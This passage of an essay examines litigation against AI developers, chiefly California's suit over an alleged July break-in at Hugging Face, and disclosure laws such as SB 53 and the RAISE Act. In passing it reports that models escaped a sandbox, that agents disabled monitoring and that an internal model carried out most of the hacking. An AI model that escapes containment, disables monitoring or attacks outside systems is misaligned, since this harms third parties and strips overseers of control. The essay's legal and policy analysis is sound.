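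The advocacy groups write that the companies assign "intolerably high odds" to "their creations" causing devastation, but Amodei's figure was for AI in general. This difference matters less here than it did in the accusations against Anthropic alone, because the five defendants include most of the leading American developers and the groups want to halt them all. The groups also write that the threat, which Amodei left vague, includes a large-scale biological attack, but their source is a 2023 news story, published two years before he gave the 25 percent figure.

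The opening paragraphs of California's complaint quote no executive on extinction. The state does mention that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which shows that the company knew of this kind of danger and makes its assurances about secure testing look worse. The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees on a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", but uses this to argue that controls are urgent, not to prove how the July attack happened.

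Lawyers distinguish between using a statement to show what the speaker knew and using it to show that the statement is true. Risk figures are much better evidence of what the speaker knew. In February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This shows that he had considered the danger, and a critic may fairly ask why he went on to lead a company that builds such intelligence. But the statement doesn't measure the danger, and it can't have been about any OpenAI model.

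Even a precise estimate of the risk of catastrophe from AI wouldn't give the probability that a particular act causes harm. Someone who puts that risk at 25 percent might think that restarting ExploitGym on July 7 had a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance of ending in a break-in. Anyone who had seen the alerts could have been reckless about Hugging Face, even if he thought extinction was impossible. A warning is stronger evidence the closer it is to the harm that followed, so the June 27 alert helps Bonta's case more than anything an executive has said about human extinction.

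However, an accusation based on conduct can also leave out the larger danger. OpenAI could settle the case, build excellent sandboxes and keep working towards a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control. The advocacy groups' case is legally more ambitious and relies on weaker evidence, but it at least concerns the decision Hubinger and Amodei were worried about.

### Saying less, and laws that require more

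California relies on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that the state also cites an announcement that agents had disabled monitoring, and a research paper on how models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other companies' lawyers may conclude that not publishing such things is safer. METR was aware of this problem while writing its report. It says that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editorial judgments, but not its conclusions. Punishing companies for disclosing incidents could do more damage than punishing a stated p(doom), because other developers can use a description of a security failure to prevent the next one.

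California's Evidence Code already bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, so that defendants aren't afraid to make them. But it doesn't clearly protect a report on what went wrong. Withholding information is risky too, since the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by handing over little more than "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages.

A better answer is to require disclosure, so that an honest company is no worse off than a secretive one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The law exempts the incident reports from public records requests, so a company can warn officials without immediately giving evidence to everyone who might sue. Starting January 1, 2027,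 New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours.

If a 15-day limit had applied to the escapes that OpenAI's staff saw around May 26, the company would have had to report them to the state by June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. But SB 53 mostly limits critical incidents to those in which someone dies or is injured, or a catastrophe has begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could plausibly have decided that the events of May didn't qualify. European law may have a similar gap. Its reporting rules might not cover the internal model that did most of the hacking, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

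Neither state law requires anyone to publish a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent would take a legal risk by telling the public that his company's models pose no catastrophic risk, but he could still decline to give a number.
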